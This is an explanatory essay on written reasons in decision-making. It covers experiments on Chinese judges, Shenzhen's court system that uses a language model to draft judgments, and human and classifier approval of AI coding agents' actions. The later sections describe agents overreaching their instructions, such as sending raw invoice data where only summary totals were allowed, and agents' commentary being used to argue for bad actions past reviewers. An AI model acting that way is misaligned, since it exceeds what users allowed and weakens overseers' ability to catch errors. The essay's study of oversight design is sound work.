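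To test the effect of readers, Liu told some judges in another experiment that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning without knowing who had written them. Of these judges, 64% ordered full compensation, compared with 62% of judges who heard nothing about students. Liu suspects that the message was too weak, because the judges were anonymous and law students have no power over them. At least in Liu's experiments, judges seem to have changed their decisions because of the thinking that writing required, not because of who might read the result. In the published article, delegating the writing to someone else reinforced the judges' biases, which also fits this explanation.

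### Good arguments for biased decisions

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, reach a less encouraging conclusion about written reasons. They again gave Chinese judges cases containing facts that should not have mattered, and these facts again swayed decisions. Katz describes one of the cases in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*. A landlord had let a tenant move in late, and judges awarded the tenant more compensation if they read that the landlord had poor moral character.

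Liu and Li then examined how judges justified such decisions. Judges who had been influenced could stretch a vague standard, argue that a rule did or didn't apply, find or deny that one event had caused another, or draw a different conclusion from the same facts. These are all ordinary legal arguments, so a reader who saw only one judgment would have no reason to suspect that the landlord's character had affected it.

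Spamann and Klöhn showed in an experiment that written reasons can completely hide an influence on a decision. They gave judges an appeal based on a real case before an international tribunal, and varied the defendant's personal characteristics and the precedent. The defendant's characteristics changed the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by up to 45 percentage points, while the precedent had no such effect. Yet the judges wrote about precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Katz thinks they were unaware of the bias. If so, asking them for more honest reasons would not have helped.

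Liu points out that Spamann and Klöhn's judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict they couldn't change, so their writing could only defend it. Judges who write before deciding can still change their answer if they struggle to find a good argument for it, as seems to have happened in the motorcycle case. The same judge's written reasons can therefore improve some decisions and disguise others.

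Judges who write first can still prejudge the case. A judge may take a dislike to Long while reading and then write towards a conviction. Liu made this harder by asking for reasons on both sides. Writing also constrains judges less when the law leaves them more room. An answer "won't write" only if the available arguments are too weak to support it, and Liu and Li's judges had vague standards that could support either side. A reviewer can defend "this plan is reasonable" just as easily, whereas "none of these servers is in use" is either true or false.

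Katz's experiments suggest that asking a narrower question can reduce the influence of sympathy. In one experiment, 339 legal practitioners interpreted ambiguous rules. In one case, they decided whether leaving out containers of drinking water counted as littering. Some read that the water was for hikers and others that it was for drug smugglers. Sympathy influenced the practitioners in two of the four cases, even when their written reasons didn't mention the sympathetic facts. It influenced people less when Katz told them to focus on the plain meaning of the rule than when they had to consider what the legislature intended or what policy would be best.

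### When rules and fairness conflict

Liu treated the answer required by law as the correct one. But sympathy for the man on the motorcycle isn't obviously a mistake, and many people would think the law too harsh on him. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, studied this kind of conflict in four preregistered experiments, with plans filed in advance. They used what lawyers call hard cases, where the formal rule conflicts with fairness in the particular case. They also tested whether an earlier ruling that followed or departed from the rule influenced the next decision, and whether giving reasons changed that influence.

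Katz, summarising this research in Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, reports that judges who justified their decisions in writing kept closer to formal rules and relied less on their own sense of fairness. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect. The finding is consistent with Liu's motorcycle case, in which having judges write their reasons first doubled the share who applied the law in full.

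Whether this is an improvement depends on the rules. It probably is for a company with good rules about deletions, since an engineer who has to write a reason would find it harder to approve an exception just because the agent's story was sympathetic. But an experienced engineer may feel that something is wrong with a plan that meets every written requirement. If she can't put the feeling into words, she may approve a plan she would otherwise have held back. Liu cites studies in which deliberation led to worse choices in matters of taste, where people often can't explain what they are responding to. A form could allow for this by accepting "I can't say why, but I want a colleague to look" as a reason to delay a plan.

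The effect may also be specific to people. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared laypeople and legal professionals with three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models' decisions, unlike those of humans. Newer models have since replaced all three and might respond differently. But a company that uses a model to review an agent's plans shouldn't assume that requiring reasons will affect the model's judgment as it would a person's.

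### Swedish judges and a witness with a criminal record

Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, tried a similar technique by post in Sweden. Their pilot study had 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges, who are members of the public sitting alongside the professionals. The judges read about an assault trial in which one witness had recently served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking, then said how much this damaged his credibility. Before answering, some wrote down why the conviction might matter and why it might not.

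Among professional judges, 76% of those who answered directly thought the conviction was irrelevant, compared with 79% of those who wrote first. Seven of the 143 who answered directly thought it counted clearly or strongly against the witness, compared with none of the 96 who wrote first. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that writing reduced the weight these judges gave to the conviction, and they call this weak evidence. Lay judges showed no sign of a benefit. About 63% of those who answered directly and 61% of those who wrote first thought the conviction was irrelevant.

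The unequal group sizes cast doubt on even the small difference between the groups. Fewer of the professionals who received the version with the writing task returned it, and the researchers excluded anyone who returned it without writing reasons. Those who remained may have been more patient or conscientious than the judges they were compared with. Comparing reviewers who fill in an optional reasons box on an approval form with those who don't could mislead in the same way, because the reviewers who fill it in properly are probably the ones who check plans anyway.

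The professionals in the study also had little bias to remove. Three-quarters of them dismissed the conviction without help, whereas Long's bribe had nearly tripled her average sentence. And Zenker and colleagues had not decided in advance which answer was correct, so a judge who gave the conviction some weight was not necessarily wrong.

### More time and more realistic cases

Judges may have less need to write their reasons first when they have a full file and enough time to read it. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, and found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the outcome. If that result is typical, there would be no such bias for a write-first rule to correct in these conditions. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial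 Decision-Making*, argue that we are likely to learn much about courts only from fairly realistic experiments, especially those with real judges. Liu's experiments used real judges but very short cases.

The short cases may be the better comparison for plan approval. An engineer who gets thirty requests a day decides from a brief summary in a few minutes or less, much as Liu's judges did. Unlike the judges, she has no legal training in setting facts aside, and she is more likely to miss a fact than to be swayed by one.

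### Reasons typed after pressing "approve"

If the approval screen lets the engineer press "approve" and then opens a box for her reasons, she is in the same position as the judges who gave their verdict on the motorcyclist first. She is likely to engage in the defensive bolstering Tetlock described.

What she writes in the box still serves the other purposes of legal reasons, informing colleagues and giving an auditor something to examine. But unlike an appeal court, which can order a new trial, an auditor who finds a bad reason the next morning can't stop a deletion that has already run. If the company wants the writing to affect the decision, the agent has to wait until she has finished it.

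Putting the box above the button would be a start, but the engineer could still decide while reading the agent's message and then write reasons to fit her decision. The doctors in the opioid trial may have done the same before placing an order. Asking for both sides, as Liu did, would make this harder. To complete "this command would be unsafe if", she might write "one of these servers is still in use". She would still need to check whether that is true, but she would know what to look up in the configuration file.

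The judges who wrote their reasons first spent about two minutes longer on Long's case than those who decided directly. At thirty requests a day, that would add an hour to the engineer's work, not counting the time she spends looking at files. A company would therefore do better to ask the two questions only for commands that nobody can undo.

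## A Shenzhen court where a language model drafts the reasons

In Liu's experiments, sympathy and dislike influenced judges less when they wrote their reasons before ruling. By contrast, judges in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen rule first, and a large language model then writes the first draft of their reasons.

Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, call this arguably the first systematic use of a language model by any court to generate judicial opinions. They describe three steps:

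1. The judge makes an initial decision.
2. The model generates reasoning based on that decision.
3. The judge revises the reasoning and gives the final judgment.

Liu and Li expect this pattern to last however good the models become, because judges will remain accountable for their rulings. Drawing on behavioural research, they also argue that the pattern may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. Their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence, so the danger is plausible but unconfirmed.

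### From the case file to the judgment

Wu (2026) describes the system in *从辅助办案到数智原生*, a newspaper report on a white paper about it. The courts introduced the system for all civil and commercial cases in June 2024 and later extended it to administrative and criminal ones. Before a hearing, it extracts names, dates, sums of money and evidence from the case file, lists the points in dispute and suggests an outline for the hearing. After the hearing, it drafts the judgment from the facts the judge has found, the law the judge has applied and the outcome the judge has chosen.

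Drafting used to take an hour and now takes less than five minutes, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*. The Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025) records that the system had helped draft 160,000 judgments by March 2025. Wu puts the total at 678,000 legal documents by the end of August 2026.

Several safeguards are meant to keep the judge in charge. The system must not offer a conclusion at the press of a button. It draws on an official legal database with traceable sources, which should reduce invented citations, and it runs on a network with no internet connection. It also logs its analysis and the points where the judge made a decision.

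Liu has since helped write guidelines for the next version, in which AI agents carry out several steps of a case. Meng and Liu (2026) drafted the guidelines, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, for a group that included the Shenzhen court. They warn that a judge might simply order an agent to "generate the judgment" and skip the fact-finding and legal reasoning. They propose that the system intercept such commands and require a person to confirm every key decision before the agent continues.

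These rules protect the judge's authority, but they also ensure that the decision comes before the reasons. In Liu's motorcycle case, judges who ruled before writing their reasons were half as likely to apply the law in full, even though they wrote the reasons themselves. Those judges worked without AI, so a rule against letting AI decide can't fix the problem.

Confirming the decision in stages may help a little, because a judge who has to decide whether a loan existed before deciding who wins could notice a gap that a single verdict would have hidden. But confirming a finding takes much less thought than writing out the reasons for it.

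### Delegating the writing

In the third study in Liu's 2018 article, judges delegated the writing of their reasons, as many judges do with law clerks, and this reinforced their biases.

Delegation reinforced the judges' biases, which suggests that having someone else produce the argument does some harm of its own. If the judges had only lost the benefit of writing, their biases should have stayed roughly the same. This harm could arise in two ways, which may well occur together.

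First, when a clerk drafts the reasons, the judge no longer finds out that a ruling "won't write", meaning that it can't be justified in writing. The clerk discovers the missing step in the argument instead, and a clerk whose job is to support the ruling will probably look for a way around it.

Second, the judge receives a competent argument for what they already thought. It can feel like a second opinion, even though the model was asked to support that conclusion. A judge who ruled against Ms Long, the robbery victim, partly out of disgust at her bribe could read three good paragraphs on excessive force and conclude that the bribe had not affected the ruling.

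A language model could have both effects, but Liu's third study concerned the kind of delegation judges make to clerks, so applying it to models is an inference. A clerk has legal training and can tell the judge that the ruling can't be justified. A model instructed to support a ruling will usually produce fluent reasons however weak the evidence, and before the judge has had time for second thoughts. On the other hand, judges may read a model's draft more suspiciously than a trusted clerk's. Shenzhen's judges also have to revise the text, and some will notice a missing step in the reasoning as they do. Liu and Li's mixed results could mean that these differences partly cancel out, or just that the effect is small.

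Another of Liu's experiments suggests that the style of a draft, as well as its content, can affect a judge's decision. Liu gave judges a criminal case called "Kill to survive". One group read the legal arguments in plain language, and the other read them in formal legal language that added no information. In the plain-language group, 27 of 39 judges (69%) convicted the defendant, compared with 19 of 43 (44%) in the formal-language group.

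Liu attributes the result to formal language putting judges in a more deliberate frame of mind. That would favour polished drafts, but the judges in this experiment read the formal language before they decided, whereas in Shenzhen the polished text comes after the decision and argues for one side. Whatever the explanation, wording alone seems to have changed the verdict of about one judge in four, and a language model can produce such wording in any quantity.

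### What a specific reason still proves

Boilerplate is at least easy for a supervisor to recognise. When a doctor types "benefits outweigh risk", anyone who reads the entry can see that it gives no sign the doctor thought about the patient. A language model with access to the file can write a paragraph that mentions the patient's age, previous drugs and kidney function, even when the doctor has given the patient just as little thought.

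Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer approves 100 plans but examines only 50 of them. When she writes her own reasons, she gives a specific reason for 40 of the plans she examined and 10 of the plans she didn't. A manager who sees a specific reason can then be 80% sure that she examined the plan, because 40 of the 50 specific reasons are for plans she examined. Once a model drafts her reasons, all 100 approvals come with a specific one, and the manager can be only 50% sure, the same as without reading the reasons.

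A reason is evidence that someone examined the case only to the extent that people who examined it are more likely to produce that reason than people who didn't. In the past, the effort of finding case-specific facts created that difference. Requiring a longer or more detailed reason no longer restores it, because the model can supply the detail too. Having the engineer name the file she opened, in a text box like the one for doctors, might once have been useful, but the name could now come from a model that read the file for her.

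A rule requiring written reasons could work in three ways, and machine drafting affects them unequally. It removes most of the effort of writing, so the rule will no longer discourage people from making the decision that needs a reason. It also removes most of the thinking that comes from composing a sentence. The judge still expects a reader, since the judge signs the judgment and the losing party can appeal. But readers who know that a machine wrote the text may learn to skim it, and the judge may then stop worrying about them.

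The draft is still useful for checking the decision, since a script or a colleague can test a claim such as "none of the servers is in use". But it isn't evidence that the person who approved it knew whether the claim was true.

A court could test whether judges examine the drafts by putting a small factual error, such as a wrong date or sum, into a sample of drafts from closed cases, asking judges to revise them as usual, and counting how many errors survive. This would be a better measure than the share of drafts that judges change, which Shenzhen's logs might show if they keep each draft beside the final judgment. A judge may leave a draft unchanged out of carelessness or because it is right, and may change a few adjectives without examining the draft.

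### Where the saved time goes

Having a language model draft the reasons could give judges more time for the disputed evidence, because much of a judgment is routine, such as setting out the parties and the history of the case. Wu reports that the system is meant to take over the repetitive work so that judges can concentrate on finding facts and interpreting the law. In some cases, sorting through a file used to take a whole day and now takes less than an hour.

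Most of the time the system saved seems to have gone into hearing more cases. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. If a judge works 2,000 hours a year, the time available per case fell by about 80 minutes, from about four hours to about two hours and 40 minutes. Quicker drafting saves about 55 minutes per document. Faster reading may have saved the rest and more, so judges could still be examining the evidence as closely as before, but nothing in these figures suggests that they have much more time for it.

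This comparison is rough because the system was already running for half of 2024, assistants do some of the work, and many cases are simple. But it fits the model of a reviewer with a queue, in which each minute of checking delays more work as the queue grows. If an employer gives reviewers a drafting tool and then raises their targets, the time meant for checking goes to meeting those targets instead.

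According to Wu's summary of the white paper, the courts' results also improved: the rate of appeals fell by 48%, and the rate at which higher courts changed rulings or sent them back fell by 65%. The white paper attributes part of the improvement to other reforms, including more specialised courts and changes in trial management, so how much the system contributed is unknown.

The second figure may also partly reflect the first. If it measures changed rulings as a share of all cases, fewer appeals would lower it automatically. With 48% fewer appeals, a 65% fall would mean that each appeal's chance of success fell by about a third. That would still be an improvement if the appeal courts are as good at finding mistakes as before.

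Fewer appeals can have more than one cause. People may accept a judgment because it is right, or because the reasons are so well written that their lawyers advise against an appeal. In the forecasting tournament, the group whose written reasons persuaded the most readers was the least accurate. Since both levels of the Shenzhen courts use the system, a judge who hears an appeal may also rely on a summary of the file from the same software that prepared the original judgment. To separate these explanations, independent judges would have to review a sample of cases from before and after 2024, with the complete files but without the drafted reasons.

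Other courts are adopting the system before anyone has published such a comparison. Baixing Guanzhu's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reports trials of the system in 23 courts across 11 provinces and the addition of its functions to the national case-handling platform. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that China's top judge, Zhang Jun, has warned that relying on algorithms puts judicial fairness at risk. Liu supports this organised adoption of AI. He told Wu that it is better for a court to run and supervise the technology than to wait for judges to start using it individually.

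### Defending a decision and challenging it

Besides drafting reasons, the Shenzhen system records what both sides say during hearings and compares their statements. In a Xinhua report carried by Newsgd, senior judge Fu Luqi described a complex case in which the system identified inconsistencies in the loan agreements and interest rates. She asked the parties about them and settled a long-running dispute in a single hearing.

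Here the software gave the judge a question she might have missed, before she had made up her mind and while the people who could answer it were in the room. If she had used it after deciding, it would have given her arguments for whatever she had concluded. One success that a judge recalls for a news agency is weak evidence, but the two uses clearly differ, because an objection gives her a reason to recheck the loan agreements and a supporting argument makes it easier to stop checking.

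*When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, an essay by a judge, warns that even if a prompt only hints at a conclusion, a model tends to build a case for it rather than challenge it. That suits a lawyer arguing one side, but it can magnify a judge's confirmation bias, especially if the judge consults the model before reading the record. For example, "Explain why this contract is void" and "Is this contract void?" may produce quite different advice on the same facts.

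Research on people gives some reason to expect challenges to help. Liu cites a study by Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) in which discussing opposing reasons made an arbitrary starting figure less likely to pull car experts' valuations towards it. Liu's judges had to challenge themselves in a similar way when they wrote reasons for both verdicts in Ms Long's case. A model could do some of that work by drafting the best judgment for the other side. But the judge would then read the opposing case instead of constructing it, and constructing it may be what helps.

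In the most direct test, judges would read Ms Long's case and choose a provisional verdict. A model would then draft reasons for that verdict, reasons against it or both, and the experimenters would measure how much the bribe still affected the final sentence. They should include cases where the provisional verdict is right, because objections can also do harm. A model that must object will find something to object to in every ruling, so the judge learns nothing from the mere existence of an objection. If the objections are fluent and mostly wrong, judges will either abandon some sound decisions or learn to dismiss all objections, as doctors do with alerts.

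Screen layout could influence which of these happens. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that the interface is critical to how judges use text from language models. A court could, for instance, hold back the drafted reasons until the judge has answered the strongest objection in a sentence or two of their own. It could also require each objection to name a document or a statement, so the judge has something to look up.

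However, objections written by the same system can miss the same evidence as its draft. If the software overlooked a receipt when it summarised the file, it will probably leave the receipt out of both. A judge who reads only the summary, the draft and the objections could weigh both sides carefully and still not learn that the debt had been paid.

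## Approving the plans and actions of AI agents

A judge in Shenzhen gets a complete draft judgment to revise, while someone supervising a coding agent usually gets only a command to approve or reject, perhaps with a sentence about its purpose. The supervisor may face that choice dozens of times a day.

### What the reviewer sees

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. The prompts tend to show the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

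Users can also have the agent write a plan before it changes anything. Claude Code then offers three options. Two approve the plan and differ only in how closely the user will supervise the edits, while the other, "No, keep planning", lets the user tell the agent what to change. xAI's *Plan Mode* lists similar options for the company's coding agent, with one key to approve the plan and another to open a space for notes on what to change. Neither product requires users to give a reason for approving.

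Software has recently taken over many of these approvals. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a second AI model, called a classifier, would check actions in place of most individual and team subscribers. OpenAI has a similar feature, which *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with 10,000 actions that Codex took inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected 7, and only 3 of the rejections ended with a question to the user.

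People who use such a system will approve far fewer actions, but the ones they still review are likely to be hard. Anthropic also recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What a high approval rate shows

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users click without reading.

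That may be true, but we can't tell from the approval rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects all 10, along with 20 harmless ones for other reasons. A careless reviewer rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless one stops fewer than one dangerous request on average. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests, yet it rejected 90.3% of test cases in which an agent had gone too far.

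A low approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, and Anthropic suggests that they scrutinise plans more than commands. But users can also choose "No, keep planning" because they want a different design or have thought of another feature, so many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

### What people miss

Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt partway through their coding tasks, to see how carefully they were checking. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

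This is the most direct evidence of shallow approval of agents' actions, though it has weaknesses. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so a developer guarding a live database might do better. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the result to justify its new default.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 it missed, testers caught only 6. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. If a company already has a good automatic reviewer, requiring written reasons adds protection only if it helps people notice commands the software misses.

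People did better in Yan's experiment, where 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Those asked to approve or reject each action stopped about as much overreach as an automatic reviewer did. But they each made only 18 decisions, and 7 of the actions went beyond the user's request. With so few decisions and so many overreaching actions, they had little chance to get bored or to start assuming that every action was fine.

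Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These self-reports probably overstate how carefully people review requests.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so checking the code is not enough, though a developer may reasonably feel that it is.

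Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. But developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands without scrutiny. They may just be careful people, or having something concrete to look at may help.

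Some experienced users supervise agents by watching and interrupting them instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have run 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Asking for a written reason with each approval would not help people who supervise this way.

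Closer involvement with plans has its own drawbacks. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with agents that help with everyday tasks, user involvement helped fix poor plans but could make good ones worse. Being involved also didn't help users learn when to trust the agent.

### Experiments on thinking before accepting

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of requiring people to write reasons for approving an AI agent's plan. The trial of responsibility prompts for doctors comes fairly close, but those doctors didn't have to explain anything. Other experiments have changed what people see or do before they accept an AI's output.

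Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

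Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

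Reviewers with the fullest screens rejected slightly more safe requests, so some of the improvement came from extra caution. But they were also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The pooled sensitivity index, *d′*, rose from about 1.3 for the plainest screen to about 1.8 for the last one. Most of the gain came from the additional facts. Stating the consequence worked better than listing the same facts in a log, but that difference could be due to chance.

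Requiring reviewers to write a reason might have achieved very little on the plainest screen. A reviewer could have written "approved recipient, correct file", which is true and specific, and still sent the auditor the raw invoices.

The wording of the question may also matter. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied 208 people who checked factual claims with an AI's help. In early trial sessions, they asked participants whether each claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so in the main experiment they asked whether to use its prediction or do more research. A company that wants engineers to check the evidence could do the reverse. Instead of asking an engineer "Do you approve this plan?", which invites her to judge the agent's argument, it could ask "Which servers will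 this command delete?", which she would need the configuration file to answer.

In the main experiment, people found the evidence the most useful source of information, but they used it less when the AI also gave a written explanation. Similarly, people reviewing an agent's plan could rely on its fluent account instead of looking at the files.

Cognitive forcing, or having people decide before they see the AI's answer, reduced overreliance in some earlier studies but had little effect on final answers in the experiments with witness statements. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why a person's own choice was worse than the AI's. People who saw these after deciding relied on wrong advice about as often as people who got ordinary explanations. If the engineer writes down an objection and the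 agent answers it persuasively, she may drop the objection even when it was right.

Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's commentary because the agent could use it to argue for a bad decision. The classifier also performed worse in tests when it saw the commentary and the results of earlier actions. This is another reason to hide the agent's argument until a human reviewer has formed her own view.

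### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

The article doesn't require them to write down why they accepted or rejected an output. This is true even of its strictest rule, which covers certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the logs must show who they were.

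The main obligations for high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026, with longer transition periods for some regulated products, according to *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas et al., 2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of these obligations, in some cases to December 2027 or later, so a company should check which date applies to its system. A coding agent that deletes test servers would normally fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

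Madeira and colleagues propose that psychiatric services go further than the Act by having clinicians give reasons both when they follow an AI's high-stakes output and when they override it, for example in decisions about suicide risk or compulsory care. They also call for research on how such documentation would affect clinicians' workload and reliance on AI.

### Which decision needs a reason

Current coding agents mostly do the reverse of what the doctors' prompts did. Users can approve a plan with one key but have to type to ask for a better one. They have to type because the agent needs instructions on what to change, but this also makes approval the easier choice.

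A small model shows how much this might matter. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a plan is flawed, *L* the trouble a flawed plan would cause her, and *D* the delay from rejecting a plan. Let *a* and *r* be the time she needs to write a reason for approving and for rejecting. Her expected burden is *pL* + *a* if she approves and *D* + *r* if she rejects, so she will approve whenever *p* is below (*D* + *r* − *a*) / *L*.

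Suppose she would lose 100 minutes to a flawed plan, and writing a reason takes a minute and a half. The table shows the highest risk she would accept.

| Reason required for | If rejection costs 2 minutes | If rejection costs 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither decision | 2% | 10% |
| Rejection only | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| Approval only | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Both decisions | 2% | 10% |

When rejecting a plan causes her little trouble, requiring reasons only for approvals makes her four times as strict. A doctor who can send a patient with a cold home without antibiotics is in roughly this position. When rejecting a plan causes her a lot of trouble, the same rule hardly changes what she approves, but it gives her a reason to write as little as possible. If she pastes in "low risk" in three seconds, the limit goes back to almost 10%, and the company gets only boilerplate from the rule.

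Requiring reasons for both decisions does not change her limit, so any benefit has to come from better estimates of *p*. Companies usually want this, unless they have decided that their reviewers are too lenient.

Reviewers can also avoid deciding on individual actions altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A company that requires a reason for every approval but leaves those settings available will push people to use them. It would do better to require a reason for changing the settings, because one change can cover hundreds of later commands.

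### Two reasons for the same database change

Suppose that an agent plans to move customers' phone numbers into a new table of a database and then delete the old column. One reviewer approves the plan with "Looks fine, low risk." Another writes:

"Deleting the old column is the riskiest step. I ran the earlier steps on last night's copy, and all 48,210 numbers arrived. I would have rejected this if any were missing or we had no tested backup."

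The short reason is boilerplate. To write the longer one, the reviewer had to compare the steps with each other, run a test and decide what result would have changed her mind. Stating what would have led to rejection works a little like Liu's instruction to judges to write reasons for both verdicts. It is most effective if she sets the standard before she runs the test, since afterwards she can choose one that the plan has already met.

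The longer reason also gives a colleague something to disagree with. The reviewer had checked that no data would go missing, but not whether anything else depended on the old column. Someone from the billing team might read her reason and point out that their software still uses it. "Looks fine" would not have shown the colleague what she had left out.

A reviewer can follow a good format and still review the plan badly. A language model could write the same three sentences, so the log should show that somebody ran the test. A reviewer could also name whichever step is easiest to check as the riskiest. To catch this, the person who reads the reasons could first pick the riskiest step from the plan, then compare it with the reviewer's choice.

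### Nine reasons instead of 150

A developer who approves 150 requests a day and spends 90 seconds writing such a reason for each would write for 3.75 hours. Requiring reasons for only the 9 most consequential requests would reduce this to 13.5 minutes. A ten-minute check of each request would add 1.5 hours for those 9, or 25 hours for all 150.

Nine is probably enough to cover the irreversible actions. In Anthropic's analysis of nearly a million actions on its public platform, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, which would be one or two in 150. The real number could be several times higher, because permission requests are presumably riskier than the average action and the 0.8% figure is Claude's estimate. Any remaining places could go to changes that are reversible but expensive, and to one or two requests chosen at random. Without the random ones, reviewers may start to assume that a request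 without a reason box is safe.

Choosing the nine by looking at each command separately would miss cases like the invoices, where the danger comes from an earlier step. Software can help by tracking where each file's contents came from. A monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to do this detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests.

### How to test the rule

A company could test whether written reasons help by randomly assigning its teams to four groups. The first approves requests as usual. The second writes reasons that nobody reads. The third writes nothing in advance, but a colleague questions its reviewers about a random sample of their approvals. The fourth writes reasons and is questioned in the same way. This would separate the effect of writing from the effect of answering to someone, which could not be separated in the case of the New York police memo. All the groups should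 see the same warnings and wait equally long before they can approve. Otherwise, the company may credit the writing with the effect of the interruption, as could have happened in the antibiotic trial.

A test of written justification should assign whole teams rather than individual reviewers, because colleagues copy each other's habits. It should also run for several months and compare the first month with the last, since reviewers need time to learn which phrases nobody questions.

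The company then has to insert plans with known flaws among the requests reviewers see. As in Anthropic's experiment, it needs to change only the text on the screen, so approving a bad plan does no damage. It should also insert some sound plans that look alarming, because otherwise a rule that makes people reject everything unusual would look like a success. The flawed plans should be rare. Ten among the 3,000 requests a busy reviewer sees in a month would be one in 300, which is far closer to normal work than an experiment where half the requests are unsafe.

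The test needs more people than many companies might expect. Suppose reviewers catch 14% of planted flaws without the rule, about the same as Anthropic's testers, and the company wants to detect a rise to 25%. If every decision is independent, it needs about 200 planted flaws on each side of the comparison for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. But one person's decisions are correlated, since careful reviewers tend to catch several flaws and careless ones none. With ten planted flaws per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, to about 380, or 38 reviewers on each side. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals raises it further. A smaller company could run the test jointly with others, or accept that it will detect only a very large effect.

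Reading the reasons takes less work. If twenty reviewers each write nine reasons a day, they produce 180. A reader who samples 5% of them would check nine a day, which takes an hour and a half at ten minutes each, and would question each reviewer roughly every other day. The reader needs the agent's logs to check whether a claimed test was run. Most companies may have to start collecting logs, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing what their agents do.

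Together, the planted flaws and the alarming but sound plans will show whether the rule has improved reviewers' judgment or only made them more cautious. If their written reasons become more alike but they catch the same number of flaws, the company is paying reviewers to write boilerplate.

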